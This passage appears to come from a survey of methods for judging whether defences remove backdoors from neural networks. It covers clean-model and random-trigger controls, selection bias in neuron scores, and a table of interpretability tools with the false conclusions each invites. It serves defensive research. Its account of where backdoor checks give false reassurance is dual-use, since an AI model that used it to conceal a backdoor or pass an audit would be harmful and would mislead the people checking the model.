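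A clean model put through the same defence. Any fine-tuning or pruning changes activations, so some of the difference between a trojaned and a defended model has nothing to do with the backdoor. Xu and colleagues used this kind of control when they added noise to the weights and biases of certain layers. At the highest level, clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.3% in the Grond model and from 94.8% to 82.4% in a clean one, so the damage wasn't specific to the backdoor. Grond's ASR stayed above 96% throughout. (Zhao and colleagues had suggested weight noise as a possible defence against Venom, which this experiment didn't test.)

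A random pattern with the same size, position and strength as the trigger shows how much of the response any disturbance would cause. Moving the real trigger is a poor substitute because the backdoor may still respond to it. Wu and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 backdoor trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right. For triggers like Grond's, the investigator also needs to run the real trigger on a clean model, because a random pattern doesn't measure how well an adversarial one works without a backdoor.

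Choosing the best neuron, layer or threshold and measuring it on the same images exaggerates the result. For example, BackdoorBench's backdoor activation ratio takes the k images that activate each neuron most, calculates the share that carry the trigger, and reports the highest share in the layer. With half the images triggered and k = 10, a neuron unrelated to the trigger has a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring 100%. In a layer of 512 such neurons, if they are independent, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will. Choosing the neuron on one set of images and scoring it on a held-out set avoids this problem.

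### What each tool requires

In the table, "as a control" means that the investigator can calculate the result without a clean model but needs one to judge whether the result is unusual.

| Tool | Needs the trigger? | Needs a clean model? | What it can show | False conclusion it most invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSR | Yes | As a control | How far the set of most active neurons changes | The newly active neurons cause the wrong answer |
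| TAC | Yes | As a control | Which neurons respond to the trigger | Pruning the top neurons removes the backdoor |
| Shapley values of neurons | Yes, or images that a detector has flagged | No | Which neurons the attack depends on | A defender without triggered images could find them too |
| Lipschitz bound | No | As a control | Which channels could react strongly to small changes | No outliers means no backdoor |
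| t-SNE or UMAP plot | Yes, to plot triggered images | As a control | Whether triggered images form a visible cluster | Mixed points mean that the response has gone |
| Silhouette score or linear classifier | Yes, or known poisoned images | As a control | How separate two groups are in the full feature space | Any separation is a sign of a backdoor |
| CKA | Yes, for a mixed set of images | Yes | How similarly two models arrange the same images | A score near 1 means that the backdoor has gone |
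| BEC | Yes | Yes | How closely a defended model still resembles the trojaned one | Every score above 0 is leftover backdoor |
| Relearning test | Yes | Yes | How easily the backdoor returns | Slow relearning proves removal |
| Removing or adding a direction | Yes | As a control | Whether the backdoor needs the direction, and whether it is enough | A low ASR means that correct answers have returned |
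| SAE features | Yes, to find the features | As a control | Which sparse features respond to the trigger | A feature that detects the trigger also controls the output |
| Attribution map | Yes | As a control | Which parts of the image support a class | A map centred on the object means that the trigger no longer matters |
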